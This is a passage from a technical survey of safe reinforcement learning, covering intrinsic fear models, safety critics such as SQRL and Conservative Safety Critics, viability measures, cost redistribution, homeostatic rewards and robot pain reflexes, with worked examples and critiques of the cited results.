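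The even split also makes the scores overstate the probability of a catastrophe when catastrophes are rare. If 1% of the states on the two lists combined are danger states, a state that precedes a catastrophe 1% of the time gets a score of 0.5, and one that precedes a catastrophe 10% of the time gets about 0.92. The scores are still useful for ranking states by danger.

A different problem arises early in training, when the agent is still unskilled and nearly always close to failure. If every episode is shorter than the fear radius, the safe list stays empty and the fear model learns to classify every state as dangerous. Lipton and colleagues therefore raise the penalty weight from zero to its full value over a set number of steps.

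In the corridor with a pit at cell 0, the penalty can steer a walker away from the pit when the task reward is sparse. With a fear radius of 3, a walker moving at random from cell 1 has a 62.5% chance of falling within three steps. The chance is 25% from cell 2, 12.5% from cell 3, and zero from cell 4 onwards. If the fear model has learned these chances exactly, the walker at cell 2 receives a smaller penalty for entering cell 3 than for entering cell 1, so it moves right and continues to cell 4.

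Beyond cell 4 there is no penalty but still no reward, so the walker moves at random and turns round whenever it comes back to cell 4. The fear model prevents further falls, but the walker still takes about 9,200 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 9,800 steps and 49 falls without the model.

Unlike a critic's estimates, the scores also persist when the walker avoids falling. In the 2016 algorithm, only episodes that end in a catastrophe add anything to the lists, so an agent that has stopped falling keeps its old danger scores, including any that are too high, because safe episodes add no data to correct them.

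### From Adventure Seeker to Atari

Lipton and colleagues compared DQNs with and without intrinsic fear on five games. In Adventure Seeker, a player needs only a few steps' notice to turn back, so they set the fear radius to 5. They set the penalty weight to 40 and phased it in over 1,000 moves. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs.

The second game was Cart-Pole, a modern version of the pole-balancing task. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step until it fails. A plain DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times during training, and its failure rate levelled off above zero.

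The researchers first tried intrinsic fear with a short fear radius. Some agents survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred failures, while others did not learn. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model gave scores above 0.5 on exactly the five steps before each failure. Five steps last a tenth of a second in this simulation, which is too late to save the pole. In the better runs, the scores were often between 0.1 and 0.5, and the researchers suspect that this gradual rise gave the DQN more to learn from.

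They therefore lengthened the fear radius to 20. With a longer radius, the same state is sometimes within range of a failure and sometimes not, so it appears on both lists and gets an intermediate score. Early episodes were shorter than 20 steps, so applying the full penalty from the start made training diverge. To prevent this, they phased the penalty in over a million steps. The agents with intrinsic fear then did far better than the plain DQNs. The researchers also tried making a DQN replay its failures more often, but this didn't help.

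An agent with intrinsic fear receives a penalty of λ for the catastrophe itself, while the plain DQN only loses its future reward. Some of the benefit may therefore come from this final penalty rather than from penalising the states that led to the catastrophe. The *Pong* result suggests that the final penalty alone wouldn't have been enough, although that result comes from a different game and learning algorithm.

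The remaining three were Atari games, with a fear radius of 5 and a penalty weight of 0.5. Agents with intrinsic fear scored higher on all of them. The improvement was large in *Asteroids*, where a spaceship must avoid drifting rocks. In *Freeway*, the clearest case of sparse reward, a chicken scores only by getting across a busy road. A plain DQN that explored at random earned nothing in a few thousand episodes, whereas the agent with intrinsic fear learned to score. The penalty doesn't reward crossing, and the chicken would be safest on the kerb. Presumably the penalty helped by keeping the chicken away from cars long enough to reach the other side by chance.

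In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, intrinsic fear raised the score but left the rate of catastrophes about the same. The agents seem to have had fewer catastrophes early in training, then moved to a style of play that earned more points but caused more deaths. With a weight of 0.5, an agent will accept the penalty when the points it can earn outweigh it. A designer who wanted to prevent the deaths would need a larger penalty.

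### How much reward the penalty can cost

The revised paper proves a limit on how much reward the agent loses because of the penalty. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's performance is its average reward per step. Let ε be the share of steps that the optimal policy for the original task spends in danger states. An agent that finds the optimal policy for the penalised task then earns an average reward in the original task that is at most λε below the best possible.

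The proof starts with the optimal policy for the original task. Under the penalty, this policy loses at most λ on a fraction ε of its steps, so its average reward falls by at most λε. The policy that is optimal under the penalty must have at least as high a penalised average. Removing the penalty cannot lower that policy's average, so its average reward on the original task is within λε of the best possible.

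With ε = 0.01 and a penalty weight of 0.5, the agent loses at most 0.005 per step. With a weight of 40, as in Adventure Seeker, the limit is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once ε reaches 0.025, the limit at that weight is 1, the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing. A good Adventure Seeker player probably has an ε above 0.025, because standing high on the hill means standing within a few steps of the edge. The theorem therefore can't explain why such a large weight worked so well there.

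The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy for the penalised task and keeps to it. Lipton and colleagues added the penalty because the DQN failed to do this on the original task. The limit also doesn't apply to the number of catastrophes, which is what a designer would most like to bound. A second theorem covers errors in the fear model. These errors matter because the optimal policy incurs a penalty for every fear score it meets, including false alarms, and each one adds to the possible loss.

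The method depends on danger building up over time. A car can't run over a pedestrian in the next second if nobody is nearby, so some states are safer than others. Lipton and colleagues warn that intrinsic fear might fail if a single action could cause a catastrophe from any state. For example, if a control panel had one fatal button that was always within reach, every state would be equally close to disaster, and the fear model would have no safer states to identify.

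### Fear learned from 38 examples

Intrinsic fear requires catastrophes to train on and a way to detect them. Sanchez and colleagues tried to avoid both requirements in Sidewalk, where stepping into the road brings no penalty, by training the fear model in advance on a small set of examples. Their approach was inspired by the way young animals learn fears from their parents.

Each example is a sequence of three steps, and there are 38 examples in each of two classes, danger and safe. For the danger class, the researchers placed the agent in a safe spot and moved it up to the road within three actions. For the safe class, they started it at a random place and moved it in any direction except towards the road. A neural network with a memory learned to tell the classes apart, partly by measuring how closely a new sequence resembled the stored ones.

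During training, the network took the agent's last three views as input and estimated the probability that they belonged to the danger class. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the agent received a penalty proportional to the estimate. The researchers tested thresholds of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.95. They also tested an older kind of fear model that takes one image at a time, trained on the last image of each sequence.

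The table compares these agents with the one that had no fear model, and its figures are again averages over five runs. The penalty per step is the total penalty divided by the episode length.

| Fear model | Episode length | Total penalty | Penalty per step | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single image | 61 | 29.6 | 0.49 | 0.000 |
| Sequence, low threshold (0.25) | 129 | 6.2 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
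| Sequence, middle threshold (0.60) | 135 | 3.6 | 0.03 | 0.000 |
| Sequence, high threshold (0.95) | 108 | 9.5 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

The single-image fear model cut the agent's survival time almost in half. The danger images all faced the road, and a single image of a road looks much the same whether the agent is walking into it or past it. According to Sanchez and colleagues, this model penalised the agent all the time, in effect for staying alive. The penalty, which they call small, averages about half a point per step in their table. At that rate, an agent that survived the full 150 steps would lose about 73 points, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. Stepping into the road stops the penalties, so the agent learned to die early, just as the corridor walker prefers the pit when the penalty per step is high enough.

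A sequence shows which way the agent is moving, so the fear model can penalise an approach to the road without penalising every view of it. With the low and middle thresholds, the agent lived longer than it did without the fear model. The threshold may have helped as much as the sequences, because it lets the penalty drop to zero in places that look only slightly dangerous. Sanchez and colleagues describe varying the threshold only for the sequence version, so we can't separate the two effects from this experiment.

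With the high threshold, episodes were slightly shorter than with no fear, but the seven-step difference is about as large as the reported spread. A high threshold produces fewer penalties for the same behaviour, yet the penalty per step was higher than with the other two thresholds, so these agents must have spent much more of their time heading for the road.

According to the paper's discussion, the low threshold generally gives the longest episodes, but in its table the middle threshold has the higher average. The paper also concludes that a higher threshold helps the agent solve the task, but there were too few successes to rank the thresholds. The reward for reaching the goal is between 0.8 and 1, depending on how long the agent takes, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation for the *Sidewalk* environment, so an average reward of 0.001 means roughly one success per thousand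 episodes.

None of the versions solved the task. PPO still explored poorly, and a penalty near the road doesn't guide the agent toward a distant goal. Sanchez and colleagues show one low-threshold agent moving to a place without penalties and avoiding anything that looked dangerous. It survived longer, but this behaviour was of limited use because the task requires walking along a road.

### Fear that depends on the action

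A self-driving car can't avoid traffic, so its fear model needs to respond to what other vehicles are about to do. In *Brain-SAD*, Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) criticise FNI-RL, a fear-based driving method from 2023, for basing its fear score on the current state alone. A neighbouring car might be in the same position in two scenes but be about to go straight in one and turn across the agent's path in the other. A score based only on the current state can be similar in both scenes, and it can also be similar for every action the agent might take.

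Lipton's penalty partly avoids this problem because it applies to the state that the action leads to, but it covers only one step ahead. Rong and colleagues' agent predicts how it and nearby cars will move over several steps, and computes fear from the predicted scenes.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, also look ahead. Their system, SAGE, trains several models to predict the next state and the probability of a safety violation for a given state and action. It then combines two quantities:

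F = βc + (1 − β)σ

Here c is the predicted probability of a violation, σ is the models' uncertainty, and β sets the balance between them. A fear model trained only on past catastrophes may give a low score to a new kind of danger, but the uncertainty term can raise the score because the situation is unfamiliar. SAGE also raises the penalty weight when average fear is above a target and lowers it when average fear is below the target. During training, an expert controller takes over if fear passes a threshold, and the agent learns from what the expert does.

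Hu and colleagues tested SAGE in simulated scenarios based on traffic recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. They compared it with FNI-RL and with SAC, a standard actor-critic algorithm without a fear signal. On 100 scenarios that the agents had not trained on, the collision rates were 21.2% for SAC, 12.4% for FNI-RL and 8.8% for SAGE. When the researchers made the other vehicles behave more dangerously, the rates rose to 43.8%, 29.0% and 13.2% respectively. SAGE drove only about 5% more slowly than SAC in these harder scenarios, so it did not avoid collisions just by driving slowly.

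However, an expert helped SAGE during training, so its lead over FNI-RL can't be credited to a better fear signal alone. When Hu and colleagues moved the agent to an unfamiliar route after 1,000 episodes, average fear rose immediately and the expert took over more often. Fear and takeovers both declined as the agent adapted. The researchers caution that the fear signal may be badly calibrated when sensors fail or a scene is highly unusual, so the expert may take over too late or unnecessarily.

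## Safety critics: predicting the chance of failure and ruling out actions

A safety critic estimates the probability that the agent will ever fail if it takes a given action in a given state, whereas a fear model estimates the chance of failure only within a fixed number of steps. Agents mostly use the critic's estimate to decide which actions to allow, rather than to change the reward.

### Learning a probability from a failure signal

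Without discounting, the pole-balancer's critic's value for a state would be minus the probability of eventual failure. A safety critic predicts that probability directly and takes both the state and the action as input, so the agent can compare actions before choosing one.

Call the estimate P(s, a). Let I(s) be 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise. After each step, the safety critic moves its estimate towards a target:

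y = I(s) + (1 − I(s))γP(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the new state and a′ is the action the policy chooses there. The target y is 1 in a failure state and the discounted estimate for the next step everywhere else. The target doesn't include the task reward. When the critic is a neural network, training reduces the average of (P(s, a) − y)² over stored steps. The failure signal spreads back through earlier states as it does in a value function.

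In the corridor with a pit at cell 0, a walker that moves at random from cell k falls with probability 1 − k/100. With no discounting, the correct estimates at cell 2 are 0.99 for a step left and 0.97 for a step right. They are almost equal because each estimate covers everything the agent does after the step as well as the step itself, and a random walker will probably fall whichever way it goes first.

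### Removing actions instead of penalising them

To use the estimates as a filter, the designer picks a threshold τ. The agent draws an action from its policy, discards it if P(s, a) is above τ, and draws again. This sets the probability of every rejected action to zero and scales up the others. Suppose the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their estimated chances of failure are 0.4, 0.05 and 0.02. With τ = 0.1, the filter removes the first action, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25.

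A penalty with a weight of 1 would instead subtract 0.4 from the score of the first of these three actions, so the agent would still prefer it if its reward were 0.5 higher than the others'. The filter rejects it regardless of reward. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where cost determines whether a policy is feasible and reward ranks the feasible ones. A strict and accurate filter would have prevented the *Seaquest* agents from accepting more deaths in return for more points.

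A threshold is also easier to choose than a penalty weight, because it is a probability and doesn't depend on the scale of the task reward. But a filter ignores differences in risk below the threshold, so with τ = 0.1 a 9% risk is as acceptable as no risk. It also needs a fallback for states where every action's risk is above the threshold.

The estimate has to cover the whole future for the threshold to limit the agent's overall risk. A filter that looked only one step ahead and allowed a 1% risk of failure at each step could leave an agent with less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 steps.

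The critic's estimates also depend on the policy the agent is expected to follow. If the corridor critic learns from the random walker, a threshold of 0.1 rules out every action before cell 89, since even a walker in the middle falls half the time. If the critic instead estimates the risk for a walker that obeys the filter, stepping left from cell 1 still has an estimate of 1 because it leads into the pit, so the filter removes it. The walker can then no longer fall, so every other action has an estimate of 0 and stays available.

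The filter prevents all the falls, but the filtered walker still takes 9,800 steps on average to reach the goal, the same as the unfiltered one. This is because an unfiltered walker that falls from cell 1 starts again at cell 2, and a filtered walker at cell 1 has to step to cell 2 anyway.

### SQRL: failing first where it is cheap

A safety critic still needs examples of failures before it can predict them. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) proposed collecting these examples first in a setting where failures do little damage, such as a simulator or a robot moving slowly. Its method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), has two phases. In pre-training, the agent learns an easy task and a safety critic together. In fine-tuning, it learns a harder task and continues to use the critic to filter out unsafe actions.

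Srinivasan and colleagues faced the same problem as in the corridor example. If the critic trains on all of the agent's past actions, it can rate a safe action as dangerous because the agent made a mistake right after it early in training. SQRL therefore trains the critic on recent runs in which the agent took only actions the filter allowed. During pre-training, the agent also picks actions whose predicted chance of failure is just below the threshold, which gives the critic more evidence about where the boundary lies.

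The program doesn't fully follow this idea, because it draws the next action a′ from the unfiltered policy when it computes the target y. Early in training, the critic predicted that most actions would fail, so a strict implementation would have wrongly rejected most of the safe ones.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below the threshold for every policy the agent tries during fine-tuning. The proof needs four assumptions, which they make for the analysis and not for the experiments:

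1. The critic is exactly right about every state and action it has experienced.
2. An action that can lead straight to failure does so with a probability above the threshold.
3. Pre-training covered all the states and actions that come up in the new task.
4. Every state short of failure offers an action that can lead to another such state.

The third assumption is hard to satisfy when the new task is unlike earlier ones. The fourth excludes states in which the agent has not failed yet but can't avoid failing. In the sloping corridor, where a walker that enters cell 10 slides all the way to the pit, cell 1 breaks this assumption because every action there ends in a fall.

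Discounting also weakens the guarantee. SQRL's default settings are γ = 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1. A failure that is certain to happen in k steps gets an estimate of 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.12 for six steps and 0.08 for seven, so the filter allows an action that is sure to cause a failure seven steps later. In the sloping corridor, the fatal step from cell 11 to cell 10 has an estimate of only 0.02. The filter would first reject an action at cell 6, when the walker is already sliding. A larger γ would fix this example, and Srinivasan and colleagues do tune γ for each task. They tune it in pre-training because doing so on the real task would cause more failures.

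SQRL was tested on three simulated tasks. In the first, a point with unsteady steps had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a long way round. SQRL fell into the lava in only 1% of episodes while learning. In the second, a four-legged robot had learned to run at 0.3 metres per second and had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time with SQRL, and about three times as often with SAC (the standard actor-critic algorithm), which had the same pre-training but no safety critic. In the third, a robot hand had to turn a cube further than before. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but SAC was better at turning it.

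These rates exclude failures during pre-training, which lasted 500,000 steps for the walking robot, as long as fine-tuning. SQRL is therefore most useful when a failure during pre-training does far less harm than one later.

In the lava task, the agent took the long way round when the threshold was 0.05 and went straight between the pits when it was 0.2.

### Conservative Safety Critics: overestimating on purpose

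An agent without a cheap place to practise has to learn its safety critic on the job. The critic is then least accurate when the agent is clumsiest. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, responded by making the critic err on the side of caution. They add a term to the training loss:

loss = κ(E_data[P] − E_policy[P]) + ½E_data[(P − y)²]

E_data averages over the actions in the agent's stored experience, and E_policy averages over the actions its current policy would choose in the same states. The first part, weighted by κ, raises estimates for actions the policy now favours and lowers them for actions common in the data. The last part is the ordinary error.

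If the critic were a table and minimised this loss exactly, each estimate would be:

P = y + κ(policy's share ÷ data's share − 1)

If an action makes up 10% of the stored choices but 20% of the policy's current ones, its estimated chance of failure rises by 0.5 when κ = 0.5, the value used in the experiments. If the action's share falls from 90% to 80%, the estimate drops by about 0.06. When the policy starts to select a previously rare action more often, the critic therefore rates that action as dangerous until more evidence is collected. The extra term is zero where the policy matches the data.

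The filter is strict as well. Bharadhwaj and colleagues set a limit χ on the probability of failure per episode, and compute the threshold from it:

τ = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate)

With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, the threshold never exceeds 0.0003. If the agent has recently failed in more than 3% of episodes, the threshold turns negative and no action can pass, because a probability can't be below zero. In practice, the agent draws up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated chance of failure, even if that estimate is above the threshold, so the rule is closer to choosing the safest available action than to applying a fixed cut-off.

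The main theorem bounds the probability of failure after each update of the policy. With high probability:

P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)γm/(1 − γ)²

ζ is the error from measuring the failure rate on a limited number of episodes, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate. δ limits how far one update may move the policy, and m is the largest change in failure risk that the new policy causes in any state. The formula shows why overestimating helps, since a larger Δ lowers the bound.

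The experiments used γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, and the paper's only general limit for m is 2. With these values, the last term is 2,800, too large to be a useful bound on a probability. Cancelling it would require an average overestimate of about 28, but the program caps every estimate at 1. The theorem is informative only if m is tiny, meaning that no update changes the risk much in any state. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

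A second theorem shows that if the designer tightens χ in proportion to one over the square root of training time, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. Four times as much training would then bring at most about twice as many failures.

The experiments covered five simulated tasks. A point robot and a car each had to cross a maze with traps, and died after 25 steps inside the traps. A robot arm had to push an upright block without toppling it, or push a block without leaving a marked area. A four-legged robot that could already stand had to walk. The conservative critic cut failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. Two of the earlier methods also came close to zero failures, but much later. The conservative critic also failed less often than a method that subtracted 10 from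 the reward for each failure.

With χ set to 0, the agent still failed quite often at first, but its failure rate dropped quickly after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say these early failures are unavoidable when the only information about danger is a failure signal. Giving the car's program 1,000 stored steps in advance, each marked as inside or outside a trap, reduced its failures considerably.

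It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the overestimation. Performance was almost the same with κ, which sets the degree of caution, at 0.05, 0.5 and 5. Since this hundredfold change made so little difference, most of the benefit may come from the filter itself. The closest comparison is with a method that also has a safety critic but measures uncertainty with a group of 20 networks. That method failed more often, but it differs in other ways too.

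### Counting the safe actions that remain

Both critics' estimates depend on the agent's future actions, so they change whenever its policy changes. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr et al., 2019) had already proposed a signal that avoids this weakness because it depends only on the system's dynamics and on which states count as failures.

A state is viable if some sequence of actions from it avoids failure forever. In one example, a spaceship hovers above the ground, and gravity gets stronger as it descends. At each step, it can fall freely or fire its thrusters at one of two levels. The top three positions are viable. In the fourth, the ship hasn't crashed yet, but even full thrust can't save it. In the fifth, it has crashed.

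The safety measure of a state is the number of actions that lead to a viable state. In the spaceship's third position, the measure is 1 because only one action avoids disaster. When actions vary continuously, as with the angle of a leg, the measure is the size of the safe range. When the measure is low, the agent has to choose its action precisely.

The sloping corridor has two actions per cell. The measure is 2 in cells 12 and above, 1 in cell 11, where only a step right is safe, and 0 on the slope. These values are the same whether the walker is reckless or careful, whereas an undiscounted safety critic rates cell 11 as perfectly safe if the walker always turns back there.

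To learn the measure, the agent keeps an estimate for each action in each state. If an action causes a failure, the agent sets its estimate to 0. Otherwise, it sets the estimate to the number of actions that currently look viable in the new state. Once every action in a state has an estimate of 0, any action that leads to that state gets 0 too, so the zeros spread backwards from the failure.

Wrong estimates of 0 can become permanent, so the method has to start out optimistic, but optimism leads the agent to take dangerous actions. To solve this, Heim and colleagues model the measure with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar inputs have similar values and reports how uncertain each prediction is. The agent then uses two versions of the boundary, a generous one to count viable actions and a strict one to choose what to do. Inside the strict boundary, it picks the action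 it is most uncertain about.

The method was tested in two small simulations. In a continuous version of the spaceship, the program started with a deliberately bad guess. After 250 steps it had almost found the true boundary, with failures on 8% of steps, or about 20 crashes. The other simulation modeled a running robot as a weight on a springy leg, and the program chose the leg's landing angle once per stride. Starting from a gait known to work, the program failed on 8% of strides, about 40 out of 500.

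Along most of the boundary, the safe range narrowed gradually, so the program could work out where it would reach zero with few or no failures. Along one edge, the range dropped suddenly, and the program had to fail there repeatedly to find the edge. Counting the remaining options can therefore warn an agent before its first accident in a region if the options run out gradually.

The method has been shown to work only in very small simulated problems, each with one state variable and one action. The definition also assumes that an action always has the same result. Heim and colleagues name larger systems as a key challenge. They recommend the approach for robots whose failures are costly but not critical, because it offers no guarantees until it has finished learning.

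### Restoring the weight of a lost future

In 2026, researchers returned to the sparsest kind of feedback, a single bit when the agent fails. Li and colleagues found that contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains on goals the robot happened to reach, gives a run that soon ends in a crash the same weight as a long run. Their corrected method, Safe-CRL, restores the missing weight in two places.

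Both corrections use what Li and colleagues call the survival mass, which is the share of a run's weight that remains when a crash cuts the run short. For a run with L steps left, this share is 1 − γᴸ. The survival mass Z of an action is the average over the runs that follow it. Z is another form of safety critic, because 1 − Z is, apart from a factor of γ, the discounted probability of failure that SQRL estimates.

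The first correction applies when the critic learns which goals each action leads to. The program multiplies each example's loss by the survival mass of its run, so a run that soon ends in a crash no longer counts as much as a long one.

The critic now has the right mixture of goals, but its scores still don't account for how long the robot will last. Two actions that lead to the same goals get similar scores even if the robot falls over immediately after one of them. The second correction trains a small extra network to predict Z, the probability that the robot hasn't failed after a random number of steps H. The program draws H separately for each stored step, and each value of H is γ times as likely as the one before it. The training label is 0 if the robot has failed within H steps and 1 if it hasn't.

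When the policy chooses an action, the program adds log Z to the critic's score. The true value of an action is Z multiplied by the chance of reaching the goal given survival, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The theory therefore fixes the penalty weight at 1. With γ = 0.99, log Z is only −0.007 if the robot has 500 steps left before a crash, so small risks are penalized mildly. With ten steps left it is −2.3, and it falls without limit as Z approaches 0, which almost rules out actions that are certain to end in disaster.

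Li and colleagues compared Safe-CRL with the uncorrected method on twelve tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They made the ground slippery for the walking robots and weakened the two-legged robot's joints. Each pair in the table shows the uncorrected method's result first and Safe-CRL's second, both averaged over five runs.

| Task | Steps at the goal | Steps survived | Episodes reaching the goal |
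|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled car among hazards | 2.2 → 2.4 | 465 → 550 | 74% → 80% |
| Four-legged robot, open ground | 277 → 684 | 422 → 911 | 87% → 81% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 122 → 371 | 300 → 768 | 62% → 52% |
| Two-legged robot, open ground | 22 → 266 | 146 → 386 | 61% → 79% |
| Two-legged robot, large course with pitfalls | 8 → 474 | 112 → 647 | 31% → 67% |

The corrected robots survived longer and spent more time at the goal in all twelve tasks. (The car's figures for time at the goal are low because its goal moves as soon as the car reaches it.) However, in five tasks, all with the four-legged robot, they reached the goal in fewer episodes than the uncorrected version, which then fell or crashed. Even with correction, the two-legged robot survived an average of 386 out of 1,000 steps on open ground, so it failed in at least 61% of episodes there.

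Nearly all of the improvement came from the second correction. In a smaller experiment on open ground, the two-legged robot survived for 114 steps with the uncorrected method. Reweighting the examples alone raised this to 146, adding log Z alone raised it to 397, and using both raised it to 413.

Li and colleagues also tried learning Z by temporal differences, the way SQRL learns its critic. This worked about as well as checking whether the robot survived on some four-legged tasks, but much worse for the car and the two-legged robot. Checking survival was simpler and more reliable, at least when the program had complete runs to check.

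### Dividing one label among many steps

Sometimes an agent has to learn only from recorded drives, without taking any of its own, which avoids new accidents. A supervisor watched each drive and stopped it at the first unsafe moment, so each unsafe drive has a single mark, at its last step. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) spread that mark over the steps that led up to it.

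The method first trains a neural network with a memory to predict whether a drive is labeled unsafe (1) or safe (0). The network is then run on the first step of the drive, the first two steps, and so on. The cost of each step is the change it makes to the prediction. The last step's cost also includes any adjustment needed to make the costs add up to the true label. The table shows this calculation for two invented four-step drives.

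| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drive: prediction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | |
| Unsafe drive: cost | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Safe drive: prediction | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | |
| Safe drive: cost | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

In the unsafe drive, steps 3 and 4 get most of the blame. In the safe drive, step 2 is risky, and step 3 gets a negative cost for getting out of danger. A standard algorithm then learns a policy from the recordings, while an adaptive multiplier keeps the total cost near a limit.

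Because the total cost of each drive is unchanged, Gelo and colleagues can prove that the same policies satisfy the limit as before and that the best of them is the same. This holds however bad the network's predictions are, because bad predictions assign cost to the wrong steps but don't change the total. The proof assumes no discounting, though, and with a discount, moving a cost to an earlier step makes it count for more.

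The method was tested on simulated motorway driving and on a robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a spherical danger zone. Each task had 5,000 recorded episodes, with a program acting as the supervisor. One comparison method assigned the whole cost to the last step. Another, which resembles a fear model, trained a classifier to recognise steps from unsafe episodes and the moments when those episodes were stopped.

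Spreading the cost reduced violations about fivefold. On the motorway, the agent did not lose a statistically significant amount of task reward compared with one that ignored safety (p = 0.35), although a test on so few training runs could easily miss a moderate loss. Maps of the learned costs suggest why the method helped. When the cost was on the last step, the critic estimated almost no danger until the car was about to violate the limit, and the classifier flagged only a small area around that point. When the cost was spread out, the estimated danger rose gradually as the car approached other traffic.

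The method was also less sensitive to errors in supervision. Gelo and colleagues moved the stopping points by up to 15 steps and, in a separate test, mislabelled a random 20% of the drives. Violations rose more sharply with both comparison methods. The results still depended heavily on the choice of limit, and under the strictest one the car left the motorway altogether.

Gelo and colleagues caution that their network learns which situations tend to come before a violation, not which actions cause it. If most drives through heavy traffic end in a violation, the network will assign a high cost to the step where the traffic appears, even if the driver did nothing wrong.

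## Bodily signals: homeostasis, artificial pain and memory of harm

Gelo and colleagues' network can assign blame only after a supervisor has marked a drive as unsafe. A body can provide evidence sooner, because a motor overheats before it burns out and a joint wears for years before it fails. An agent that senses such changes can evaluate its own condition at every step, even if the external reward is always zero and no catastrophe has happened.

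### Reward as a fall in drive

Animals keep their temperature, blood sugar and other bodily quantities within narrow limits, a process known as homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this process into a reward. They describe the body as a list of numbers, each with a set point, the value that suits the animal best. The drive D measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward for a step is the fall in drive:

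r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose drive is the squared distance of a single quantity from its set point. Moving from a distance of 3 to a distance of 2 gives a reward of 9 − 4 = 5, while moving from 1 to 0 gives only 1 − 0 = 1, so the same meal is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Moving from 0 to 1 brings a penalty of 1 and moving from 2 to 3 a penalty of 5, so the penalty for further harm grows as the body's condition worsens.

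The squared distance also makes the agent avoid gambles. From a distance of 3, a guaranteed move to 2 earns a reward of 5. A gamble with equal chances of ending at 1 or 3 has the same average distance, but it earns 8 or 0, an average of 4. Even a critic that only averages over possible returns therefore learns to prefer the safer option.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to the set points as it can, provided that it discounts the future. The sum of the discounted rewards simplifies to:

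D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the agent can raise its total reward only by lowering the later drives. At γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the set point from a distance of 3 earns 8.51. If it first moves out to 4, it earns 6.19. At γ = 1 the later drives have no weight and both routes earn 9, so an undiscounted agent has no reason to avoid a dangerous detour as long as it expects to come back.

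The agent can also learn to act before its condition gets worse. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an animal that receives a cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers its body temperature. The simulated animal learned to warm itself at the cue, as real animals do. When experimenters gave real animals the cue without the alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal.

### Staying away from the brink

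An animal can't learn that a body temperature of 45°C is fatal by trying it, and Keramati and Gutkin argue that their agent can learn to avoid such a state without reaching it. They simulated agents that started 30 units from the set point and moved one unit up or down at each step, without knowing at first which direction was better. Such an agent initially moves at random, so its chance of taking ten steps in a row in a given direction is only about one in a thousand. Each step away from the set point brings a penalty, so when the agent returns to a state it has already visited, it is less likely to move away from the set point again.

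One agent never went more than 40 units from the set point in a million steps. Among 100,000 agents that each took 1,500 steps, the largest distance was 61 units. So the agents learned to avoid extreme states that none of them had visited. A critic that receives only a failure signal can't do this before its first failure.

However, the agents had no information about at what point the body would die. If it had died at 50, at least one of them would have died. The result also depends on small steps and, like intrinsic fear, on danger that builds up gradually.

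Such a signal can warn of a danger only if approaching the danger changes the agent's body. In the corridor, if cell 1 scratches the walker's casing, a sensor that counts scratches gives the walker a penalty for each visit, even though the task reward stays at zero. But if the floor beside the pit is smooth, the walker's body is in the same condition at cell 1 as at cell 50, so the drive gives no warning of the fall. A robot's drive also doesn't change when the robot breaks a vase, because the damage is outside its body.

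The designer also has to decide what happens to the drive at death. If death simply ends the episode, an agent whose condition keeps getting worse may learn to die early, as one did in Sidewalk. This risk grows if the agent becomes less able to look after its body as the body deteriorates, which *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) calls vulnerability.

Mistaken sensing causes a different problem. Animals use taste and smell to estimate how food will affect their bodies before they digest it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals like saccharin because its taste leads them to overestimate how much it will reduce their hunger. Their proof holds only if such estimates are right on average.

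Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) report in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that later researchers have combined homeostatic rewards with deep neural networks and used them on a real robot. Yoshida and colleagues see these rewards as a complement to curiosity, which could help an agent find the food or water it needs. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) points out that bodily needs still constrain an agent even when nothing around it is new.

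### Pain reflexes in robots

Nociception is the detection of stimuli that may damage the body, as distinct from the experience of pain. Roboticists who write about "robot pain" usually mean only this detection and the response to it. *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain* (Kuehn and Haddadin, 2016) models a virtual skin two centimetres thick, filled with artificial neurons. The deeper an object presses into the skin, the more neurons fire. The model also responds to the speed of the contact, the pressure and the number of repeated contacts.

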